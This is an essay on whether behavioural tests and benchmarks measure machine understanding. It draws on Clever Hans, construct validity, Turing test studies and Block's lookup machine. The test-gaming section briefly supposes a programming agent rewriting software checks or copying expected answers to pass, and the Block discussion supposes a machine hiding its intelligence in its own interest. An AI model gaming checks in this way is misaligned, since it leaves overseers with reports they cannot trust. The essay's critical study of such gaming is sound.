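# Behavioural Tests of Machine Understanding: When They Measure Understanding and When They Measure Skill at the Test

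## What a test of understanding claims to measure

A behavioural test of machine understanding is a set of questions or tasks used to judge, from an AI system's answers alone, whether it understands something. Psychologists have long used such tests on people and animals, and they discovered the main difficulty early on, which is that a subject can give right answers for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to unintentional cues from his questioners.

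Clever Hans was a horse owned by Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin who had spent years instructing him. By 1904 Hans seemed able to add, multiply, read, spell and work out the day of the week for a given date, mostly by tapping a hoof. He also answered strangers' questions when von Osten was away. A commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, checked for tricks and found no intentional signals and no unintentional signals of the familiar kinds.

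In the experiments that settled the matter, described in *Clever Hans* (1911), Oskar Pfungst varied whether anyone present knew the answer. When he showed Hans numeral cards that nobody else could see, Hans tapped the right number in 8 percent of 49 trials, compared with 98 percent of 42 trials when the questioner knew the numeral. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right, and 29 of 31 when they repeated the trials with both men knowing the sum.

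Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans gave 2 right answers in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, against 89 percent when he could. Hans was watching the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the taps reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this by giving the signals on purpose. When he asked for three plus four but kept still until the fourteenth tap, Hans tapped fourteen times.

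None of this changed the fact that Hans answered nine questions in ten correctly under ordinary conditions. It refuted the claim that his score showed arithmetic and replaced it with the claim that he could detect movements thousands of spectators had missed. Admirers had also cited the way he tapped faster when the answer was a large number, as if he knew how far he had to go. But von Osten leaned further forward for large numbers, and the angle of his lean set the pace. More of the usual exhibitions could never have revealed that Hans was relying on these movements, because the questioner at an exhibition knows the answer, so a horse that calculates and a horse that watches heads will tap the same number.

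### The parts of a benchmark

AI researchers do most of their testing with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the ability of interest), a task that stands in for it, a metric that turns answers into a score, and the claim that people make from the score.

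Their worked example is GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school mathematics problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI released with *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). In one problem, reprinted in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the solver must find the total, which is 72. The solutions take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should be able to solve every problem. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems like Natalia's. The metric is exact match, which scores only the final number and ignores the working. Cobbe and colleagues noted that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and exact match gives those full marks.

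A person might conclude from the same GSM8K score that a model can solve these particular problems, that it can solve grade-school word problems in general, that it can reason mathematically, or simply that it can reason. Each conclusion covers more untested cases than the one before and needs more support. Bean and colleagues judge GSM8K broadly valid as a measure of performance on grade-school problems, but ask for more clarity when people interpret scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Loose claims are common in the field. Of the benchmark papers they reviewed, 78 percent defined the phenomenon being measured, nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

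### Constructs, and two ways to miss them

We cannot directly observe reasoning in a model or a person, so we infer it from test results. Psychologists call such an ability or trait a construct. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people that test performance is assumed to reflect. Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about the construct that gives the test its name. Cronbach and Meehl held that construct validity is in question whenever no single outside measure and no agreed body of content is good enough to define the quality being tested. This is hardly a concern for a spelling test, since people can more or less agree on a list of words, but it applies fully to a test of understanding. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*,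 notes that users do not much care how a system does on a given mathematics benchmark, but do care whether it can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file their taxes.

Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) gives the usual names for two classic ways a test can miss its construct. The first, construct underrepresentation, occurs when a test leaves out part of the ability. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bars calculators and so uses numbers that are easy to handle on paper. A model's score on it is therefore a poor guide to how the model does with large numbers, which language models have struggled with.

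The other threat, construct-irrelevant variance, means that scores differ for reasons outside the construct. Pupils who already know the passage in a reading test by heart score too high. Scores can also be too low, as when weak readers who know their history lose marks because a history test is written in difficult prose.

What counts as irrelevant depends on how the tester defines the construct, and Messick calls the matter "tricky and contentious". For example, GSM8K's problems require reading comprehension as well as calculation. The reading is irrelevant if the aim is to measure arithmetic, but central if the aim is to measure reasoning about described situations. Cobbe and colleagues gave their models a calculator so that arithmetic errors would not dominate the result, in effect treating accurate calculation as irrelevant to what they wanted to measure.

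### Convergent and discriminant evidence

One way to find out which construct a test measures is to see what else its scores correlate with. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they are unrelated.) The test might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. A psychologist then finds that the scores correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense each student is, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Correlations with other measures of the same construct, like the first two, are called convergent evidence. The near-zero correlations with measures of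 different constructs are discriminant evidence, and here they make ambition an unlikely explanation.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ranked 53 AI models on each of 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are separate abilities, and the benchmarks measure them separately, then a model's rank on one reasoning benchmark should predict its rank on another reasoning benchmark better than it predicts its rank on a knowledge benchmark. Often it did not. A single ability score per model also predicted the answers to individual questions about as well as separate scores for reasoning and knowledge did.

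The BBQ benchmark seems to be mislabelled as a test of social bias. In a typical item, the model reads that Maria and John often go to the gym together and must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model may pick John because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks. The format of a test matters too. In a comparison of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than a shared subject did.

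A high score on a typical reasoning benchmark is currently weak evidence for reasoning as opposed to knowledge, but it does not follow that reasoning and knowledge are one thing in language models. Developers who train a larger model on more text tend to improve both at once, and that alone would make the rankings agree. Kearns found that model size predicted performance so strongly that statistical estimates of separate abilities tended to become proxies for size, and Desai and colleagues say that their analysis does not remove a general factor of this kind.

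### Competence and performance

Test scores can understate a subject's ability as well as overstate it. The usual way to describe this is with the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence, the underlying ability, and performance, what a subject shows on one occasion under particular conditions. The classic example is a nested sentence such as "The nurse the boy the dog bit called arrived." It follows the rules of English, but most speakers stumble over it. The standard explanation is that they know the rules but run out of working memory.

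Some obstacles to passing a test are specific to language models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a false-belief test, in which the subject has to predict what a person with outdated information will think or do. A base model, which has learned to continue text but not to follow instructions, may fail because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the right continuation a higher probability than the alternatives.

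Not everyone accepts that the distinction carries over. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) contains the objection that nothing in the design of current models suggests that more time or memory would change how they treat nested sentences, so those limits hide no competence. That may be right about grammar, but it fits arithmetic less well. When Cobbe and colleagues trained a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to write out its steps, it solved 20.6 percent of the GSM8K test problems, compared with 5.2 percent when they trained it to give only the answer. The two versions had different training, so this is not a pure case of one competence under two conditions, but having room to write out the steps clearly mattered.

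The distinction is easy to abuse, since an admirer can attribute any failure to performance. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) sensibly proposes that a failure shows the ability is missing only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with having it. The rival explanation needs a test too. Pfungst tested his explanation that Hans was responding to head movements by moving his own head and predicting the taps.

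### Test-gaming

Test-gaming here means getting a high score by methods that would not work on the untested cases the score is taken to represent. It can be unintentional, and it happens in four main ways.

Test items may contain clues that make a shortcut possible. A shortcut is a rule that gives right answers on the test items because of an accidental regularity in them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an image classifier that identified horses almost perfectly, but its skill depended on a copyright tag that many of the horse pictures carried. Later sections of this report cover language tests that models passed in much the same way.

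The system may also have memorised the answers. Language models learn from enormous amounts of text, which includes published test questions. When a model's training data contains test items or their answers, researchers call it contamination.

A third route is tuning. Developers try many methods and keep those that raise the score on a popular benchmark, so after some years the methods they have kept suit that benchmark in particular. This can happen even if no model has seen a test question. Bean and colleagues compare the effect to contamination, which they think is likely even when developers act in good faith.

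Finally, the system may cheat. A programming agent, for example, is a model that can run commands on a computer. If it has to repair software until the software passes a set of checks, it could rewrite the checks, or find the file with the expected answers and copy them.

Only this last route resembles deceit by the system. In the other cases the system does what its training fitted it to do, and people make the mistake of reading too much into the result, as they did with Hans. Carl Stumpf, the psychologist who directed the investigation, wrote in his introduction to Pfungst's book that if von Osten had deliberately trained the horse to follow such signals, he would have been both a fraud and a genius, and that he was probably neither.

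### What people expect of someone who understands

All this assumes some idea of what the score should be evidence for. People who say that a child understands halving usually expect her to handle cases she has not met before, use the idea outside the lesson, such as when sharing a cake, and explain why the method works. They also expect her to tell which changes to a problem affect the answer. If Natalia becomes Ahmed, the answer stays at 72, but if "half as many" becomes "twice as many", it rises to 144. Language models have not always met even the modest expectations among these. Kearns cites several studies in which paraphrases, or new names in arithmetic problems, shifted scores drastically.

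Views differ on whether meeting all of these expectations would be enough for a system to understand. On the behavioural view, to understand is to have the right capacities for behaviour. On the inner-process view, whether behaviour shows understanding depends partly on the processing that produces it, so two systems might give identical answers even though only one understands. On the validity-argument view, a score is evidence for an ability only if a chain of supported inferences connects the two, and the strength of that evidence depends on how well supported the inferences are.

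## The view that the right behaviour is understanding

People who hold the behavioural view think that understanding, like fluency in Italian, consists of behaving in the right way. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Stuart Shieber (2007) contrasts fluency with having a cold, using two imaginary pupils. Peter is at home coughing, and his friend Victoria says he is faking a cold to get out of school. She could be right, because a cold is caused by a hidden germ, and Peter can cough without it. Pietro has just chatted for an hour in perfect Italian, and Victoria says he is faking fluency to get a scholarship for Italians. This claim is silly, because there is nothing more to being fluent than speaking like that.

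The comparison does not prove anything, since critics deny that understanding resembles fluency in this way. But it does give some reason to think that anyone who says a machine could answer every question well and still understand nothing ought to say what is missing. The critics Shieber lists agree little about this. John Searle thinks it is intentionality (the way thoughts are about things), Donald Davidson thinks it is semantics, and Ned Block thinks it is a certain richness of information processing.

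### Turing's replacement question

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) asked "Can machines think?" He thought that studying how people use the words would reduce the question to an opinion poll, so he replaced it with a game. In this game, now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which.

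Turing replied to critics who wanted more than outward signs that, on their view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks would be to be the machine. The same standard would stop anyone from knowing that other people think. In daily life we avoid this problem through a "polite convention that everyone thinks". We credit a colleague with opinions without inspecting her brain, so anyone who accepts conversation as enough in her case needs a reason to demand more from a machine.

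Conversation is also a harder test than it looks, because the judge can choose each question based on the last answer. The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport recalls in *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) that Turing compared his game to an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In Turing's example, the examiner asks a candidate who has written a sonnet about "a summer's day" whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the candidate answers that it wouldn't scan. A pupil who had only memorised a commentary on the poem would struggle when the examiner asked about something the commentary left out.

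The philosopher Daniel Dennett was probably the test's most determined defender. In a 1985 chapter that Shieber quotes, he called it "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking" and defied anyone to improve on it. He meant the unrestricted version, and Firschein's summary of the chapter for an AI mailing list, *Turing Tests* (1986), mentions his complaint that weakened versions were everywhere. As a reader's review, Steve Reads' *Daniel Dennett, Brainchildren* (2010), paraphrases him, the test is demanding because an intelligent conversation draws on experience of the world, humour, a grasp of why someone is asking, and much else that people do without noticing. On this view, nothing could sound intelligent without being intelligent.

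In a later essay, *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett argued that Turing's move was simply scientific and that people were wrong to see it as behaviourism. He said that thinking, whatever it is, should have observable effects, and he compared the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which makes it obvious whether the ball went in. On this reading, thinking could be an inner process, and the claim is only that nothing without it would pass the test. That is easier to defend than the claim that understanding just is a capacity for the right behaviour, but it is partly a prediction about what engineers can build, and it could turn out to be false.

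### From a single pass to a capacity

The more ambitious claim, that the right behaviour is understanding, owes a lot to Gilbert Ryle. Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) quotes a 1949 passage in which Ryle explains dispositions. To call a glass brittle is to say that it breaks easily, not that some further thing inside it causes the breaking. If understanding is like brittleness, then to say that a child understands halving is to say what she would do with cakes, prices and unfamiliar sums, and there is no separate inner act of understanding to look for.

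Michael Dummett applied a similar idea to machines in 1976, in another passage that Block quotes. He held that if a robot behaved in all the ways essential to speaking a language, we could credit it with implicit knowledge of what the language's sentences mean as justifiably as we credit a human speaker. We could do so even if its mechanisms were entirely different from ours.

Block thinks the behavioural view is false, but he stated it more carefully than most of its defenders. He starts with a crude version that equates intelligence with passing the Turing test, where intelligence means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else. This version makes the test infallible, so nobody could ask whether a machine had passed by luck or failed for some irrelevant reason. Yet a monkey hitting keys at random has a minuscule chance of typing an hour of good answers. Shieber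 doubts that anyone ever held this version. Turing himself proposed repeated trials in a 1952 BBC discussion, with juries that would sometimes face a real man so that they could not just say "machine" every time.

A better view equates intelligence with a disposition to give sensible answers. Block drops the judge here and supposes, as a large concession to behaviourists, that they can define "sensible" without assuming what they want to prove. A lucky pass no longer counts, because the disposition covers what the machine would have said to other questions. But one can be intelligent without being disposed to show it. A paralysed person is not disposed to answer anything. Hilary Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors, the "super-super-spartans", who feel pain but have no tendency to behave as if they do. A machine might likewise hide its intelligence because it believed that showing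 it was against its interests.

Block's best version replaces the disposition with a capacity. A system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks, "whatever they may be". A disposition can be written as a list of conditionals of the form "given this input, this output". A capacity adds a condition to each line: "given this input, and given that the system is in this internal state, this output". The internal states include working speech organs and a motive to answer. The paralysed person therefore keeps the capacity, since she would answer if her muscles worked, and so does the actor who plays dumb, since he would answer if he wanted to.

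The opposite kind of actor, who pretends to have what he lacks, is not a problem for this view either. People can fake pain, but it is hard to see how anyone could fake intelligence well enough to have a good answer to every possible question, because pretending that well would seem to require intelligence. Block agrees that the usual objections to behaviourism fail here. His own objection relies on an imagined machine that looks up each answer in a stored list.

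Block admits that the capacity version is sketchy about which internal states to allow. Someone who has never studied Italian would speak it well if she were in the internal state that years of study produce, but she does not have the capacity now. The capacity version therefore has to allow conditions that let someone use an ability she already has, but exclude conditions that give her a new one. This distinction is usually easy to draw for people, but it is harder for a language model, whose behaviour can change drastically when a user adds instructions.

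### A finite sample of a capacity

People who hold the behavioural view can recognise test-gaming too, because a capacity to answer anything covers far more questions than any examiner could ask. Pfungst examined only Clever Hans's behaviour, and found that the horse failed when nobody present knew the answer. If arithmetic is a capacity for certain behaviour, those failures are enough to show that Hans couldn't do it, since the capacity covers those sums as well.

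A benchmark samples a model's behaviour, and the sample can be unrepresentative. The GSM8K problems are all short, so a model could do well on them and still be very bad at solving problems with thirty steps, or at noticing that a problem leaves out a number it needs. Someone can therefore believe that understanding is nothing more than behaviour and still regard a benchmark score of 95 percent as poor evidence of understanding.

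This makes the view more plausible but harder to apply. Shieber asks how anyone could know from a sample of a system's behaviour that it has a capacity, without a theory of how it works inside. A later section examines his statistical answer.

### The three-party Turing test

In March 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that language models had passed a three-party Turing test. According to *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* (2026), UC San Diego's account of the published study, this was the first rigorous trial of such models by Turing's method. Each interrogator used a split screen to chat by text with a person and a machine, and after five minutes had to decide which was the human. Nearly 500 people took part, some of them undergraduates at the university and others recruited through a website that pays research participants.

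Jones and Bergen mainly tested GPT-4.5, from OpenAI, and LLaMa-3.1-405B, from Meta. In some chats they gave these models a persona prompt, an instruction to adopt a specific human character and communication style. They included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, and OpenAI's older GPT-4o as baselines.

| System | Persona prompt | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% |
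| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% |

Interrogators who could not tell the machine from the person would choose the machine as the human half the time. With the persona prompt, LLaMa's results did not differ significantly from those of the people it competed with, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they chose the people.

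The ELIZA result is instructive because the program is so simple. Joseph Weizenbaum designed it to imitate a psychiatrist. According to Block, it looks for keywords and ranks them, with "father" above "everybody", so it answers "My father is afraid of everybody" with one of its stock replies about fathers. It also turns "me" into "you" and stores sentences containing "my" to bring up later. When nothing matches, it uses a last resort such as "Who is the psychiatrist here, you or me?"

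Interrogators chose ELIZA over a live human 23 percent of the time. If everyone who could tell the difference chose correctly and everyone else guessed at random, almost half of the interrogators were guessing. Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes, so the machine would win at least 30 percent of the time. That would be a weak pass mark, because GPT-4.5 reaches it without a persona and ELIZA is not far short of it.

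The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, but it is hard to believe that a description of a character doubled what the model understood. On the capacity version, one could say that the model already had the ability and the prompt brought it out, as a motive to answer would for the actor who plays dumb. But the prompt brought out an ability to seem human, and Block's definition is about the ability to give sensible answers. Bergen says that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, and that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. The lowest win rates fit this. GPT-4o can discuss far more than ELIZA, yet interrogators chose them as the human about equally often, presumably because neither sounded much like a person.

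An interrogator who splits five minutes between two chats can sample tone, humour, small talk and a little general knowledge, but has little time to find out whether the other party can follow a long argument, rework a problem after one of its conditions changes, or use a new idea a week after learning it. The undergraduates did slightly better than the online group, possibly because they could ask about things that students on the same campus would know. The models also passed as human in Jones and Bergen's replication with 15-minute chats, so the result does not depend on the five-minute limit, but extra time widens the sample only if interrogators use it to probe.

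### Gullible judges

Weizenbaum's secretary once asked him to leave the room so she could talk to ELIZA in private. Block uses the story to argue that whether a machine thinks cannot depend on how gullible its interrogators are. A slightly better program might fool almost everyone and still be mindless. Judges can also wrongly reject an intelligent machine because its style of thinking seems machine-like.

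Someone who accepts the capacity version can grant all of this. On that version, the judge is only an instrument for finding out whether the answers are sensible, so an unreliable judge is a reason to find a better one, not to reject the view. Dennett distinguished friendly conversation from what he called "aggressive probing", and Block himself says that ELIZA rarely fools people for very long if they set out to explore what it can do.

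I think this reply works as a defence of the view, but it gives up part of Turing's proposal. The appeal of the original game was that anyone could be the judge, and in 1952 Turing wanted a jury of people who were not experts on machines. A judge who probes well needs to know which questions a system without understanding would get wrong, so the test becomes an examination that is only as good as its questions.

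Rapaport, by contrast, accepts that the result depends on the judges. He compares the Turing test to a television cooking contest, where the winner is whoever made the dish these judges liked best, and concludes that intelligence is in the eye of the judge. He calls judges "credulous" if they treat a chatbot as intelligent after an ordinary chat, and "incredulous" if they check for the features that experts expect of intelligence. His view explains why people disagree about the same model, but it gives up the idea that one of the judges might be mistaken, which most people want a test to settle.

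### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe a split between people who attribute the models' performance to human-like capacities and people who attribute it to shallow pattern matching. Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, hold about as strong a version of the first view as anyone. They argue that ChatGPT is "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" on a par with humans, with its own beliefs and desires (quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, 2026).

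They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They argue that making sense of this behaviour means crediting the system with a whole network of connected mental states. They say they are not functionalists, so they do not rely on defining mental states by their causal roles. Their argument requires behaviour to be good enough evidence of understanding, but it does not assume that understanding consists in behaviour.

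Much of the book's opening attacks two common arguments against the view that language models understand. One is that a language model is "just" autocomplete. Cappelen and Dever reply that a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also valuable. A sceptic might add that text prediction fully explains everything the model does. They answer that if "everything" includes understanding questions, the sceptic has conceded that the model understands, and if it excludes understanding, the sceptic has assumed what was to be shown.

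The other argument is that a model has no mind because it makes mistakes. Cappelen and Dever call this the "Performance–Existence Fallacy". Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody doubts that they have minds. If aliens with perfect recall denied that humans have minds because we cannot remember what happened 742 days ago, they would be wrong. These examples are persuasive about whether something has a mind at all, but benchmarks usually have a narrower purpose. A child who keeps failing at halving has a mind, but her mistakes are good evidence that she does not understand halving.

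In a 2026 comment article in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of UC San Diego rely more directly on test performance. They argue that we should judge machines as we judge one another, by increasingly demanding kinds of evidence. The first tier is adequate conversation, the second is expert work such as gold-medal performance at olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. They judged that the models of the time had reached the first two tiers. Few humans reach the third, so they concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, these models have it too. Erika Johnson summarised their case for the University of California.

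Chen and colleagues do not require perfection, a body or a human-like way of thinking, and they point out that people also have false memories and biases. Their argument is Turing's polite convention backed by much stronger evidence. It assumes that the same performance is equally good evidence for a person and a machine. We can infer a lot about a teenager from an olympiad medal because we know roughly what else teenage medallists can do, but that knowledge does not automatically carry over to a language model.

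Rapaport agrees with these defenders about method but disagrees about the verdict. He holds that a judge should respond to a system's output, regardless of how the system produced it, just as we judge people without examining their neurons. But in January 2026 he denied that current models were intelligent, and gave a long list of things they lacked, including plans of their own and a concern for truth. He warned that the list might date quickly, and the entry on planning has, now that agents plan and carry out long software tasks. Other entries are hard to reconcile with his method. For example, he grants that models seem to revise their beliefs when corrected, but objects that they don't use a belief-revision module to do it, which is an objection to the system's internal workings.

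## The view that the inner process decides

Block calls the inner-process view psychologism. He holds that two systems could behave identically in any circumstances, yet only one of them might be intelligent. He argues for this by describing how to build a system that can give all the right responses but has no intelligence.

### A machine that looks up its replies

Block considers all the conversations that two parties could type in an hour, taking turns with one sentence each. The number of possible conversations is enormous but finite, because typing speed limits their length and English has a limited number of typable words. Most of them are gibberish. Block picks out the ones in which every reply by the second speaker is sensible. Nonsense counts as a sensible reply if the first speaker types "Let's see you talk nonsense". A large, clever and well-funded team could in principle write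 out the whole list. To make the replies convincing, they might give the answers that Block's Aunt Bertha would give if her nephew asked her silly questions at a keyboard.

The machine contains this list and a simple search program. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the judge responds, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, and so on until the hour is up. In a smaller variant, the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point in the conversation, so the list becomes a branching tree.

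A judge cannot expose the machine by asking an odd question, because the programmers have prepared for every sequence of letters and spaces. Writing online as NedBlock (2010), Block pointed out that one of these sequences describes a laser and another a similar device that would break the laws of physics. The programmers have to answer each as an intelligent person would. The machine could not answer questions about this morning's news, but an intelligent person stranded on an island couldn't either.

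The machine can therefore reply sensibly to any series of remarks, which is all that the capacity version of the behavioural view requires, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If he is right, the capacity to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. The full list would have more entries than there are particles in the universe, but Block's argument requires only that the machine be logically possible, since one possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about what intelligence is.

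The same method works for behaviour other than typing. A robot's eyes could deliver pictures as grids of black and white dots, like newspaper photographs. The robot could then receive only a finite number of picture sequences in a given time, and programmers could in principle prepare a movement for each. An intelligent being could have eyes like that, so Block concludes that a robot that looked up its movements in a table could act as intelligently as a person in every possible situation.

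### Martians and a chess player

Block uses a thought experiment to show that caring about inner processes need not be prejudice against minds unlike our own. He imagines that we meet Martians, trade with them, write for their journals and enjoy their films. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours, much as two engineers might design a reasoning machine differently. One machine might apply rules of inference directly to English sentences. The other might first translate the sentences into an artificial language that displays their logical form, which simplifies the rules but adds the work of translating. Block thinks it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians are not intelligent. His view rules out at least one kind of process but may allow any number of others.

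Another objection is that Block has merely redefined "intelligent". We normally call people intelligent because of what they say and do, and he has added a condition about what goes on inside. Block replies with a story about Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems to be a genius. Jones has Black against one and White against the other. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move onto the second board, copies the second grandmaster's reply back onto the first, and so on until the games end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, and Jones, who got the method from a comic book, is sure to score one point out of two. Anyone who learns this stops treating the games as evidence of his intelligence. So our ordinary concept of intelligence already allows that a good performance can be misleading because of how it was produced.

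That answers the charge of redefinition, but it gives less support to the verdict on the lookup machine. Jones could not keep playing well if one of the grandmasters went home, so a behaviourist can say that he never had the capacity to play well. Block himself makes a similar distinction when he compares his machine with a two-way radio. A radio gives sensible answers only because someone at the other end hears the questions, whereas the lookup machine has the whole capacity stored inside it.

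### Whose intelligence is it?

Block says that all the intelligence the lookup machine exhibits belongs to its programmers. He does not think this is true of every machine that people build. If engineers gave a machine general ways of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents helped shape it. But if the lookup machine makes a clever pun, some programmer thought of that pun as a reply in that exact conversation, and colleagues could say, "Jones thought of that pun—he is so clever."

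In a footnote, however, Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident, without any programmers. It is unintelligent, then, because its own processing is so elementary. The programmers only explain why its replies look intelligent anyway.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks we cannot simply dismiss the table as unintelligent. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that cognitive scientists have built a working computational model of a human mind. An automatic procedure could then convert the model into a table by applying rules of program transformation, without anyone thinking up the replies. Programmers do something similar on a small scale when they compute answers in advance to save time later. If the model had mental states, McDermott argues, we should grant them to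 the table too, since it is an optimised version of the model.

A defender of Block can reply that the model did its thinking while the procedure was filling in the table, and that the table only preserves the results, as a recording preserves a conversation. This seems right about any single answer in the table. But the defender is assuming that thinking has to happen when the question arrives, which Block's example does not establish. McDermott has at least shown that "it only looks things up" is not a complete argument.

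Block is not sure what he would say if humans turned out to work by lookup too. If the word "intelligence" refers to whatever goes on in human heads, he would have to admit that his machine was intelligent. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" The atheist would have to grant that God would exist in that case, but can still be an atheist. Similarly, Block can deny that humans work like his machine, and he thinks both common sense and cognitive psychology support him. If the word does work this way, his verdict on the machine depends partly on how humans actually work.

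### Is the behaviour really intelligent?

Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its processing. He argues that the example therefore actually supports some version of behaviourism. Following Wittgenstein, he says that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

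People do things with language that the typing machine does not. Someone who promises to bring an umbrella will usually fetch one, whereas the machine only types the promise. McDermott points out another weakness, that judges who compared notes might notice the same table was behind all the conversations. In the tree version, for example, everyone who opened with the same remark would get the same reply.

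These differences in behaviour give Ben-Yami's objection some force against the machine that Block describes first, but less against the robot. The robot would fetch the umbrella, because its programmers have prepared a movement for everything it might see. It would eventually reach the end of its table, but Block replies that people die too, and that programmers could prepare enough material for a typical human lifespan. A critic therefore has to name some behaviour that the robot lacks or accept that it is intelligent. Accepting this is not absurd, because a robot that could live among people for seventy years without anyone noticing is harder to compare to a toaster than a machine with an hour of typed replies.

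### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room, from 1980, is better known than Block's machine and leads to a more sweeping conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* recounts the thought experiment. Searle, who speaks no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand out in response to those that come in, and he identifies the symbols only by shape. He gets so good at this that people outside cannot tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word. Searle concludes that a computer running a program does not understand either, since it has nothing that he lacks.

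According to the systems reply, the man in Searle's room is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the paper, and the whole system may understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The system would then be part of him, and he would still not understand Chinese. But this does not show that the system fails to understand it. In a passage reprinted in Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Block's Reply*, Block points out that if Bill has never sold uranium to North Korea, it does not follow that Bill's company never has. McDermott similarly complains that people judge the lookup machine by its simple search program when they should consider the whole table.

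Intuitions about such cases are also easy to sway. Block reports a counterexample from the philosopher William Lycan, who asks us to imagine being the size of a molecule and standing inside a person's brain. We would see only molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that their motion had anything to do with experience.

Searle's claim is much stronger than Block's. Block rules out a particular way of producing answers but says that some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, so on his view it matters a great deal which program produced a test score. Searle holds that manipulating symbols by their form can never be enough for meaning, so running a program can never be enough for understanding, even if the program simulates every firing synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. If he is right, neither better tests nor any discovery about a model's computations will help, because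 a perfect score from an ideal program would still not show understanding.

### A weak demand and a strong one

People who say that the inner process matters may be making either of two demands. The weak demand is that the answers did not come from certain disqualifying processes, such as looking up stored replies or relaying someone else's. The strong demand is that the answers came from a particular kind of inner organisation.

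Block's argument supports only the weak demand. He says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence needs. He suggests that this richness may have something to do with applying abstract principles of learning and problem solving, but admits that he cannot say much more. He does not think he has to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied that paper clips are alive even if we had no better definition.

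Even some defenders of behavioural tests accept the weak demand. Dennett, who firmly defended the Turing test, told Block that he favoured amending the definition to require that a system give sensible responses without explosive growth in the searching it has to do. Block replied that this is already a condition on the inner process, and he is surely right.

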